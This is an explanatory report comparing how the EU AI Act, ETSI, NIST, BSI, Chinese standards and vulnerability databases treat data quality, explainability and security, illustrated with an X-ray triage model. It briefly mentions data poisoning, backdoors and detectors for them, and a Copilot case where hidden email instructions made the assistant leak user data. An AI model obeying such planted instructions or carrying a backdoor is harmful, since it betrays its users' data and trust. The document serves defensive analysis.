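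The certificate also wouldn't automatically prove that the labels were correct. The words "in so far as" mean that somebody would have to check the labels first. The danger is that a scheme might define integrity as accuracy, as the draft standard does, but test it by comparing hash values. The provider might then claim a presumption that its labels were correct even though nobody had checked them against the X-rays.

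If explainability were part of the security assessment, evaluators would need to watch doctors use the heat maps, and a well-defended model could lose its security certificate because the doctors found them confusing. The provider would also have a new reason to submit explanations that make its model look good, which worries BSI. The hospital might find a single certificate for everything convenient, but if that certificate were refused, it would have to read the full findings to learn whether the problem was a security weakness or confusing heat maps.

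### The Cyber Resilience Act

Complying with a second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU. It doesn't apply to products covered by the EU's medical device regulation, so the triage model's provider can't use this route. A better example is a program that employers buy to rank job applicants, which is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment.

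Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a program counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold. The program must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. The maker's processes, such as handling newly found vulnerabilities, must meet that act's requirements too. The maker's declaration of conformity must also show that the program reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

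The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find. The new paragraph omits the words "in so far as", but the recital includes them and states that the relationship between the two laws should not change. A provider would therefore be unwise to treat the shorter wording as a wider exemption.

Presumptions can also build on one another. A product with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, as far as the certificate covers them, according to the copy of the law published by Springlex (2024). Meeting those requirements then counts towards compliance with the AI Act. Anything the first evaluators missed could go unexamined at each later stage.

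That makes the definition of cybersecurity more important here than for the X-ray model. The applicant-ranking program may have learned from past hiring decisions, and the main worry about its data is whether those decisions were good. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect the integrity of data against manipulation or modification that the user has not authorised. This covers tampering but not whether the past decisions were good. If the AI Act counted data quality as cybersecurity, a declaration based on access controls and software updates might be accepted as evidence about the quality of the hiring decisions.

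The Cyber Resilience Act sometimes splits the assessment as well as the duties. Under the AI Act, the makers of many high-risk systems may assess their own products. But if such a system is also a product that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, its cybersecurity must be assessed under that Act's procedure, as Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* shows. The maker would then follow one procedure for cybersecurity and another for everything else, including data quality and transparency.

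### The draft standards

Few providers would want to work out from the Act alone how many wrong labels are too many. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help. Following one gives a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirements, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. (ETSI EN 304 223, a security standard for AI written outside this process, does not give that presumption.)

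The planned standards follow the Act's division of duties fairly closely: prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity and prEN 18284 covers data sets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 sets out how to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, in test data as well as training data. A provider that followed it would have to deal with the test-label mistakes that Oakden-Rayner described.

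The data standard also has to deal with poisoning. James Davenport, who leads the working group on data, outlines a June 2025 version of the standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline has headings for poisoned data and poisoned annotations, and both refer the reader to cybersecurity. Similar headings on removing bias refer to the work on bias. The data standard can then concentrate on accidental errors without ignoring attackers.

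This works well enough once somebody knows the cause. An auditor who has just found 3,000 wrong labels doesn't know it yet, and would have to apply both standards until they found the cause in the logs or provenance records.

The cybersecurity draft also covers only problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. A provider could follow it fully and still run the triage software on an unpatched server. Because some techniques are immature, the draft allows a provider to use an alternative when a measure is not reasonably attainable and justify the choice in its documentation. That seems fair, given how badly some poison detectors perform, but two models that follow the standard could have quite different defences as a result.

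A third standard, prEN 18229, has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists changes in security status and data quality measurements among the events an AI system might record. One log could therefore serve both the security assessor and the data quality assessor. Under the draft, logs should also show whether a system was operating as the version its provider put on the market. That would help an auditor confirm that the model in the clinic is the one they inspected.

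StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the second part as covering transparency. The entry from the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also has an abstract about transparency, but its title is "Accuracy and robustness", probably left over from an earlier plan. These entries don't show where the rules on accuracy and robustness will end up, which matters because a cybersecurity certificate creates no presumption of conformity for either.

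The drafts are at different stages. Most have reached the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote:

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | Project, begun in September 2024 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
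| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the dates for the cybersecurity draft and lists the draft as not yet harmonised. The enquiry was due to last 12 weeks, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), so voting should have ended around 30 July. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the data standard's status, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the end date of the German enquiry on human oversight.

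None of these drafts gives a presumption of conformity yet. The most advanced is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work and doesn't specifically address data, explanations or attacks.

### When the duties start

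The standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed them up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready, and lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before that deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

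The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 as planned, the Commission will have nearly eleven months to review and cite it before the first of these dates. It will have about six months for the logging standard.

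The triage model's provider may also face fewer duties than the Act now imposes. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. For example, if it decided that medical device law already covered accuracy adequately, the provider would have to follow the accuracy requirements in that law instead of those in Article 15.

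A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of its triage model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For other buyers, a model with bad labels could stay in use under the old rules indefinitely. Thoroughly relabelling the X-rays and redesigning the model around them might bring it under the new rules.

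## Where do security standards and guidance outside the AI Act place these properties?

A provider outside the EU, or one that may keep selling an old model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, can still have its model assessed against a security standard. How far that assessment covers the labels and the heat maps often depends on whether the standard uses "shall" or "should". "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Neither word makes the standard compulsory. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), for instance, defines "shall" as a requirement, but the code as a whole is voluntary.

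### The British code and the European baseline

The British government published its code in January 2025 and intended it as the basis for a wider standard. ETSI adopted that standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. According to WiredGov, the British government plans to update its code to match the standard.

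Explainability appears under Principle 4, on human responsibility. Developers "should" make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, "such as by ensuring that models outputs are explainable or interpretable". Explainability is optional both because the aim is only a recommendation and because explainability is only one example of how to achieve it. The supplier of the triage model could leave out the heat map and still claim to follow the standard.

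The next provision is stricter. Where human oversight is a risk control, developers or operators "shall" design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight reduce the risk. If the hospital's risk assessment relies on radiologists to notice tampering with the model, the hospital has to verify that its measures help them notice it. If they can't do so without reasons for the scores, the hospital needs explanations in practice, although the provision doesn't name them. If the hospital relies instead on a nightly comparison with a second model, this requirement doesn't apply. Explainability is therefore a possible control, and whether the hospital needs it depends on its other controls.

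ETSI's May 2025 implementation guide, written for an earlier version of the standard, applies each provision to four invented systems. One is a fraud detector, and the guide suggests using LIME or SHAP explanations so that operators can see the main factors behind a decision and step in. Slack and colleagues showed that both methods can be manipulated into giving misleading explanations, so a hospital could use such explanations for daily oversight without accepting them as proof of how the model makes decisions.

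The guide suggests a better way to check whether oversight works, which is to test the people doing it. For the fraud detector, this means checking whether reviewers can tell real fraud from false alarms. The hospital could do the same by giving its doctors a set of old X-rays, some with scores it knows to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong scores they correct with and without the heat map. The result would show whether the map helps as a control, which can't be judged from its presence on the screen.

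The guide also uses a broader notion of security than the standard does. The risk it gives for the provision on explainable outputs is that users cannot oversee the system properly, "leading to failures and harm", which involves no attacker. Its advice on ranking risks lists model drift and bias as "AI-specific vulnerabilities", alongside adversarial manipulation. These examples and suggestions are not mandatory, but an assessor who had read the guide could understand the job differently from one who had read only the standard.

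### Does the baseline require correct labels?

Data quality has a firmer place in EN 304 223 than explainability because of how the standard defines sanitisation. Principle 5, on protecting assets, requires developers, operators and the people in charge of the data to check and sanitise data and inputs. They must do so again when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The standard defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove "errors, inconsistencies and malicious content". Read together, these passages require the supplier to remove wrong labels even if no attacker put them there.

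The drafters may not have intended the requirement to cover that much. It is a sub-point of a provision on protecting sensitive data against unauthorised access, which suggests that they had intruders in mind. It also sets no measure or threshold, so a supplier could delete corrupted files and duplicate images, leave 3% of the labels wrong, and say that it had sanitised its data. An assessor would object if they applied the definition strictly, but probably not if they went by the provision's heading.

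Other requirements in the standard also extend beyond attacks. Developers and operators must ensure that systems withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as adversarial attacks. X-rays from a badly set scanner are unexpected inputs, so the baseline brings into security something that the AI Act treats as robustness. (The draft cybersecurity standard for the Act, prEN 18282, is narrower, with its definition built around malicious third parties.)

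Operators must also give users guidance that highlights the system's limitations and potential failure modes. If the hospital knows that its model does worse for patients under 40, it has to tell the doctors, but it doesn't have to find more X-rays of young patients. This seems a sensible division for a security baseline, since doctors who know about a weakness can allow for it, while somebody else decides whether the model is good enough to use.

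Principle 8, on documentation, deals with provenance. If training data came from public sources, developers "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. A developer that later hears of an attack on a particular site can then check whether its data includes the poisoned pages.

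The explicit duty to record the origin of training data covers only public data. For other data, listing the sources is only recommended. Suppose a supplier trained its model on a public X-ray collection and on images bought from 50 clinics. The explicit duty would cover only the public collection, although a clinic's employee can plant images just as a stranger on the internet can. A separate requirement for an audit trail covering the life cycle of datasets may fill this gap, but it would have been simpler to require suppliers to record the origin of all training data.

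Principle 9 requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but it mentions neither data quality nor explainability, so a tester can follow it without looking at any X-rays. It also recommends that operators and developers use independent testers with skills relevant to their system, and that developers check that outputs don't let users reverse engineer secret parts of the model or its training data. At the hospital, a tester following the second recommendation would check whether the heat map leaks such information.

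Principle 12, on monitoring, comes closest to mentioning interpretability. Under it, developers and operators "should" monitor a system's internal states where this could help them address security threats or support later analysis. For example, they could use a probe to check the triage model's activations for a known trigger. Limiting the recommendation to cases where monitoring could help is wise, because such tools performed unevenly in TrojAI and AuditBench. The principle also recommends analysing logs for unexpected behaviour from data drift or data poisoning.

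### Explicability as a security committee sees it

The ETSI committee that wrote the baseline also wrote *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification that treats "explicability" as the British word for explainability. But it defines the word more broadly, as the property of an action that people can account for or understand. Most of its requirements concern records.

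The first part, static explicability, is a set of documents that should let a lay person understand the main data flows and processing steps. It has five elements:

| What the documents cover | Status |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the system and the role of AI in it | Mandatory |
| Where the data come from and how somebody verifies the source | Mandatory |
| What each data source is for | Mandatory |
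| How the developer judged the quality of the data | Strongly recommended |
| Who is liable for correcting errors and for maintenance | Mandatory |

Data quality is the only element a developer may leave out. The supplier of the triage model would have to tell the hospital where the model's X-rays came from, but not whether anyone had checked their labels.

ETSI's example is a garden camera that tells cats, dogs, foxes and badgers apart. A lay person who has read the documents can test the claim by walking a dog past the camera, or by checking that a deer doesn't register as any of the four. This works because almost everybody can recognise a dog. Hardly any patient could run a similar test on a chest X-ray, so patients would have to rely much more on the documents for the triage model, and the optional element matters more there than it does for the camera.

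The second part, run-time explicability, is a service that collects "irrefutable evidence" about the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it. One aim is to make an AI component's involvement in an action undeniable. This is very close to non-repudiation, one of the extra properties in the old note to ISO/IEC 27000, but ETSI distinguishes them by intent, since explicability is meant to explain actions and non-repudiation to settle disputes.

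Recording every decision in full could overload a fast system, so developers choose which events to log and must identify them in the documentation. Each record must be sufficient to identify what triggered the event, and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware, and the data with its supply chain. An investigator could use such a log to establish which version of the triage model scored a particular X-ray. That would help show whether somebody had swapped the model, but the log would not explain to the doctor why the score was low.

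ETSI's run-time explicability is therefore mostly traceability, and it serves to provide evidence. Security assessors have little reason to object to it, because they have always wanted good logs. But the specification does not show that security bodies now require AI to be explainable in the sense that the hospital's doctors mean.

The specification also requires designers to publish the accuracy they expect, which is unusual for a security document. They should do so by giving precision and recall. In one of ETSI's examples, a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats. The system marks eight animals as dogs, and five of them really are dogs:

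precision = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

recall = 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 42%

For triage, a hospital would probably worry more about recall. ETSI sets no minimum for either measure, and notes that both are reliable only when measured against inputs with known answers. If the supplier used mislabelled test X-rays, it could publish misleading figures in good faith and still meet the requirement.

An annex on data quality links the subjects most closely. It states that many commonly perceived threats to AI can be classed as data quality problems, and it lists six metrics, from accuracy to timeliness. But the annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it. It also looks unfinished, because the column for each metric's role in AI is filled in only for uniqueness, and "validity" has no definition.

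The annex does raise one useful doubt about the suggestion, in ETSI's report on data supply chains, that people could detect poisoning by looking for values far outside the norm. According to the annex, such a filter may not be practical if it also throws out real variation, and an attacker can sway opinion without changing data much. The poor results of outlier detectors on poisoned text and code support this doubt.

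### Openness and Kerckhoffs' principle

The specification calls for openness. To address the concern that open systems are easier to attack, ETSI draws on Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is known. Similarly, ETSI wants AI systems to stay secure when the purpose of their algorithms, data and model is public. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, it would expect full openness at least towards the assessors.

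The comparison with ciphers is only partly valid. A cipher's key is separate from its design, so the owner can replace a leaked key. The triage model's parameters are the closest equivalent to a key, but replacing them means training a new model, and an exact gradient explanation helps a rival copy them. ETSI acknowledges that methods for combining openness with protection against theft are still being studied. Kerckhoffs's principle still supports openness towards assessors, because a defence that works only while the assessor doesn't know how it works has little value.

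The specification's approach to trust is less convincing. ETSI would give a trust value to each relationship in a system, including those with its data sources, and add the values up, but it leaves the way of measuring them for further study. If the values were plain numbers, a system with scores of 9, 9 and 1 would beat one with three scores of 6, even if the 1 belonged to the training data. (ETSI calls it a "vector" sum, which might keep different kinds of trust apart.)

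ETSI's committee on securing AI treats both unintentional flaws and attacks as part of its work, but keeps them separate. Its overview of the field, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), puts bias, ethics and explainability under "Design challenges and unintentional factors", and poisoning, evasion and backdoors under "Attack types".

### Advice from security agencies

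In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and 19 international partners endorsed them. According to the copy from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), the guidelines cover all types of machine learning, and AI systems need their own guidelines because they face new kinds of vulnerability in addition to existing threats.

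Under these guidelines, a developer choosing a model weighs how well people can interpret and explain its outputs, and the quality, relevance and diversity of its training data, against other factors such as whether the model suits the task. Smaller, more transparent models may have benefits over large ones that are harder to interpret.

In May 2025, Australia's cyber security centre and its partners issued joint guidance on AI data security. It gives data quality a bigger role because it also covers accidental problems, but it offers little on explanations because its subject is data. Like the 2023 guidelines, it is advice, so a supplier cannot fail it as it could fail a "shall" requirement. An assessor could still take questions from it to ask the supplier.

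### Catalogues that keep the properties side by side

Germany's BSI published its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) in 2021. The catalogue has separate groups of criteria for security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. It builds on BSI's general cloud security catalogue, which covers ordinary computer security. An auditor checks the service against the criteria and writes a report that customers can read.

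In AIC4, data quality and explainability are requirements in their own right, and neither has to earn its place by stopping an attack. The provider has to work out how much explainability its service needs, which depends on what customers will use it for. A film recommender and a triage tool would get different answers. The hospital would receive one report from one audit, but it could see whether the labels or the defences were the problem. That avoids the main drawback of a single certificate for everything. (BSI's later doubts about post-hoc explanations concern how an auditor should test this, and they don't remove the reason for asking.)

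AIC4 covers only cloud services, so it does not apply to a triage model that runs on the hospital's own computers, though an auditor could still use its structure.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also lists security and explainability separately, but it is less specific. Data quality isn't one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under the framework, organisations evaluate each characteristic and weigh them against one another for the intended use, but there is no pass mark for any of them.

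NIST is also developing the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft focuses on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It describes the AI Risk Management Framework as covering responsible use broadly and pointing to the Cybersecurity Framework, among other tools, for cybersecurity. On that division, explainability would belong to the AI Risk Management Framework and attacks on the triage model to the Cybersecurity Framework.

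The draft doesn't keep strictly to this. According to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment*, its considerations include AI audits to address needs specific to AI, "like explainability". Explainability therefore appears in a cybersecurity document as a subject for audits, although it is still a separate characteristic in the broader framework. An organisation that used both documents would encounter explainability twice, for different reasons, and one that used only the new profile might think it was a security matter.

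The profile may still change. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST's control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, should provide more detailed guidance. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a NIST official expected a draft for predictive AI that summer and one for agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. The predictive AI overlay is the one that would suit a triage model, and it is the most likely of NIST's documents to turn a general remark about data into a control that an assessor can check.

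NIST's other recent work focuses more on attacks and evidence. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack taxonomy, which focuses on agents and still classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals. For incidents, MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its guidance on logs to cover provenance, forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle.

### China's wider boundary

Part of the disagreement disappears in Chinese, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A Chinese committee writing an *anquan* standard doesn't have to justify including accidents, whereas Parker, writing in English, did. The word is translated as "security" in the English title of China's basic requirements for generative AI services, but as "safety" in the title of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

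China published three national standards for generative AI in April 2025, and they took effect that November. They cover services, training data and data annotation, and all three titles begin with "Cybersecurity technology". The standards are formally only recommended, but a provider whose public chatbot could influence opinion has to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities, so it can't easily ignore official guidance on what that assessment should contain.

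The 2024 technical document on which the services standard builds shows how the wider boundary applies to labels. Reviewers must check a sample from each batch of ordinary annotations. If they find inaccurate ones, annotators must redo them. If they find illegal or harmful content, the provider must discard the batch. Both rules apply whether or not an attacker caused the problem. By that logic, the hospital's wrong labels would fall under the security assessment, although its triage model only scores images and so is not a generative service.

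The document also requires providers to inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be acceptable (a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 unacceptable items). "Acceptable" means free of the harms on an official list, so the test mainly checks for harmful content, not accuracy. Like other random samples, it would also be a weak defence against poisoning.

Explainability is treated less strictly. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists both poor explainability and data poisoning among the risks that come from the technology itself. The framework is guidance, so it identifies poor explainability as a problem developers should work on but doesn't give assessors a test for it.

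The first group of harms on the 2024 list is content that violates "core socialist values", so a chatbot could fail on *anquan* even if its answer is accurate and well explained. People who favour a broad scope elsewhere have quite different goals, but once security means more than resisting attackers, somebody has to decide which other harms count, and a security assessor has no special authority to do that.

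### Vulnerability databases

The same boundary applies in the databases where people report flaws. The CVE programme gives each publicly known software or hardware vulnerability an identifying number, which security teams around the world use to find out what they need to fix. Its rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability.

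AI products can meet that test. In 2025 Microsoft's Copilot assistant received a CVE number after researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make it leak a user's data. A bug in the triage software that let a stranger replace the model would also qualify. Wrong labels would not qualify, because they make the model worse without giving an attacker anything to exploit. The model's weakness on very pale X-rays is harder to classify, because an attacker could use it to corrupt the output, but the maintainers might well see it as an ordinary limit of the model's accuracy.

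The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a much broader range of failures, which it classifies under security, ethics and performance. Data poisoning falls under security, poor data quality under performance, and lack of explainability under ethics. A researcher who found that the triage model did badly for patients under 40 could report it there even if no attacker was involved. AVID calls all three kinds of failure vulnerabilities, but readers can still use its categories to decide which kind of expert to consult.

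Many security teams use scanners that look up CVE numbers automatically, and a failure recorded only in AVID will not appear in their results. Someone responsible for the model's clinical performance at the hospital would have to look for it. But if CVE listed every inaccurate model, security teams would receive many reports of failures they could neither judge nor fix.

### The documents compared

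| Document | Data quality | Explainability | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK government's code | Control: "shall" check and sanitise data | Possible control: "should", as one example | Voluntary, with mandatory provisions |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | Evidence: origin mandatory, quality method strongly recommended | Evidence: mandatory documents and event logging | Voluntary, with mandatory provisions |
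| 2023 multinational guidelines | Factor in choosing a model | Factor in choosing a model | Advice |
| 2025 AI data security guidance | Part of data security, including accidents | Little role | Advice |
| BSI's AIC4 | Separate requirement | Separate requirement | Criteria for an audit |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No characteristic of its own | Separate characteristic | Voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile, draft by Megas and colleagues | Not settled | Subject for audits | Voluntary |
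| Chinese documents on generative AI | Part of the *anquan* goal: inaccurate labels must be redone | Listed as a risk | Recommended standards and guidance |
| CVE | Only if somebody can exploit the flaw | Only if somebody can exploit the flaw | Condition for a CVE number |
| AVID | Performance failure | Ethics failure | Voluntary reporting |

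## Is it better to assess the properties together or apart?

A hospital that wanted to follow several of these documents could choose a joint assessment, in which one team examines the triage model's labels, explanations and defences and reaches a single verdict. It could instead choose separate assessments, in which a security tester, a data specialist and somebody who studies how doctors use software each reach their own verdict. Somebody checks the labels either way, but the arrangements differ in what the assessors are likely to miss and in what the hospital can conclude from the results.

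### What a joint team would notice

Security assessors and data quality assessors need many of the same provenance records and logs. Separate teams would ask the supplier for them twice and might receive different versions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes packages of evidence that an organisation could reuse under several governance standards.

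A joint team is also more likely to notice when solving one problem makes another worse. Suppose a hospital has collected 100,000 X-rays, 6,300 of them from patients under 40. A security tester finds that one clinic can't say who had access to the 2,000 X-rays it supplied, and advises the hospital to drop them. This is a sensible precaution against poisoning, but the clinic serves a university, and 1,500 of its X-rays are from patients under 40. Without the clinic's X-rays, the share of younger patients falls from 6.3% to 4.9%, and the model may do even worse for a group it already serves badly. If a data specialist working separately had approved the collection before the deletion, neither specialist would report this.

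Defences can interfere with one another in similar ways. For example, differential privacy can spoil heat maps. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers often evaluate the principles of trustworthy AI one at a time, although improving one can help or harm another.

In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues warned mainly against rival standards. They wrote that it would be "inefficient and even counterproductive" for cybersecurity specialists and AI specialists to produce separate sets of standards for the same characteristic, because the sets might contradict each other. They had the same concern about conformity assessment, where different standards might prescribe the methods for different characteristics. Some characteristics overlap, and others may conflict, as transparency and cybersecurity sometimes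 do.

Explainability is a more recent example. A supplier could meet ETSI's specification on explicability largely with documents and event logs, yet fall short of the AI Act because doctors can't interpret the system's output. A manager told only that the system was "explicable" wouldn't know about that shortfall.

People who prefer separate assessment can accept nearly all of this. Bezombes and colleagues' remedy is to settle who does what and keep the cybersecurity and AI committees in touch. That is an argument against having two definitions of explainability, but a separate assessor could apply the single agreed one. Two assessors can also read the same records. The deleted X-rays are a stronger objection to separate assessment. The data specialist could repeat the check after every change, but somebody has to realise that a change calls for it, and a security tester worried about a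 clinic's access logs has little reason to think about patients' ages.

### Why specialists might work apart

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety and security work in opposite directions. Safety specialists try to stop a system from harming the world around it, whereas security specialists try to stop the world, often an attacker, from harming the system. A wrong label that makes a patient with pneumonia wait too long is a safety problem, while an intruder flipping the label is a security problem.

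The methods differ too. Khlaaf considers threat modelling a poor way to find harms that a system causes when it works as designed. A tester who asked only who might attack the triage model would miss the X-rays of patients who had already been treated. Conversely, rechecking a random sample of labels rarely exposes planted images.

Few people are competent to assess both security and the other properties. For example, few can both search a model for backdoors and read a chest X-ray. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that no standard adequately described the skills needed by organisations that audit, certify or test AI systems, and warned that bodies without those skills could make bad assessments and even distort the market. A body asked to assess more properties is more likely to lack the skills it needs, unless it hires more kinds of specialist.

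Even when all assessors share the same evidence, those without the relevant expertise can misread it. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), some people whose AI system came under attack treated unusual readings as proof of an attack. One concluded this only because a dial pointed to red, though two others realised that red was not a reliable sign. A security tester could similarly mistake an odd heat map for evidence of an attack when a radiologist would recognise the effect of a pacemaker.

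The hospital also has duties to different people, since it owes its doctors reasons they can use and may owe its supplier secrecy about the model. If a single team reduced the detail in the heat maps to protect the supplier, it might report the change as a reasonable compromise. With separate assessments, someone would at least have to tell the doctors' assessor that the maps had become worse.

Another objection is that "security" could come to mean every good property. Data quality is usually included because bad data can cause harm, but the same reasoning would justify including fairness, energy use and good customer service. Khlaaf warns that using security terms loosely can create a false sense of assurance, and gives red teaming as an example. In cybersecurity, the term means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to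 mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. A buyer who reads that a chatbot has been through red teaming may therefore believe that its maker has practised defending against attacks.

The last objection is that assessing the properties together could make security certification less rigorous. A security tester can report that a scanner found 45 of 50 planted backdoors, and another laboratory can repeat the test, but a rating for explainability may depend on which doctors the assessor asked. Bezombes and colleagues observed in 2023 that standards on trustworthiness had few developed requirements or metrics and lacked methods for conformity assessment. If a security certificate depended partly on a weak measure of explainability, two competent laboratories could disagree about whether to issue it, even if they agreed on the result of every attack.

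Supporters of joint assessment can reply that security measures aren't always rigorous either. Khlaaf cites literature that describes the threat scores security practitioners assign as subjective, and detectors of poisoned data have a mixed record. Explanations can also be tested properly. For example, a trial of how well doctors spot wrong scores with the heat map is at least as rigorous as many security tests. General ratings of explainability are weaker, and assessors should avoid them whether they assess the properties together or apart.

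Their reply about the meaning of "security" is stronger, because a joint assessment doesn't have to be called a security assessment. Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can contain a threat model. Khlaaf also says organisations typically split such assessments among teams with backgrounds in fields such as policy, safety, security, engineering and law. Putting security inside a wider assessment keeps most of the benefits of working together without making a wrong label a security failure. The arguments for joint work therefore support coordination more than they support widening the security assessment.

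### What practitioners do

Interviews in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) give some idea of what happens when machine learning and security teams work apart. The 21 people interviewed built models or prepared data for them. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place. Several had little or no contact with their company's security staff, and one said of the security team, "we live in two different sets of worlds".

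Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Some interviewees assumed the security or IT department did it, while others took precautions that nobody had asked for. People who trained models often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and some considered it safe simply because it came from inside the company or from a client. An attacker can exploit this division of work, because poisoning happens during data collection but the damage appears when somebody uses the model.

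The interviewees tested their models, but mostly for accidents. They tried negative numbers, very large numbers and unusual formats, and one offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. None monitored their models for attacks. One team compared its current data with the previous month's, which could by chance reveal a crude poisoning attempt.

Both sides of the argument can use these findings. The gap between the teams supports joint work, but the tests also suggest that machine learning staff may forget about attackers if a company leaves all the checks to them. These companies failed to define who was responsible, which nobody who defends separate assessment recommends. Mink and colleagues suggest promoting people within machine learning teams who speak up for security, which would work under either arrangement. They recruited through a freelancing website and sought variety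 instead of a representative sample, so the interviews are better evidence of how defences get left out than of how often it happens.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) found a different confusion, in that practitioners often did not distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary computer security. It interviewed 15 people from companies with fewer than 200 employees. One thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, when an attacker could upload bad data as a user. Someone who believes this might accept good access controls as proof that nobody had poisoned the data.

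Some interviewees had defences they didn't think of as defences. Three used explainable models, but only one did so deliberately for security. Others had people check the model's work for reasons unrelated to attackers. If the hospital's error rate fell and it stopped rereading labels to cut costs, it might remove a security control without telling its security staff, who didn't know they relied on it.

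When asked about their companies' goals for AI, 13 of 14 respondents named performance, six named explainability and six named security. So these companies treated explainability and security as different goals. But *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners about their most pressing security challenges, and some of the answers were about explainability, bias and drift. At least some practitioners therefore use "security" in a broad sense that includes these properties.

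Companies have to be more precise when they tell outsiders which flaws to report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws at all. Those that did accepted some kinds much more readily than others:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
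| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
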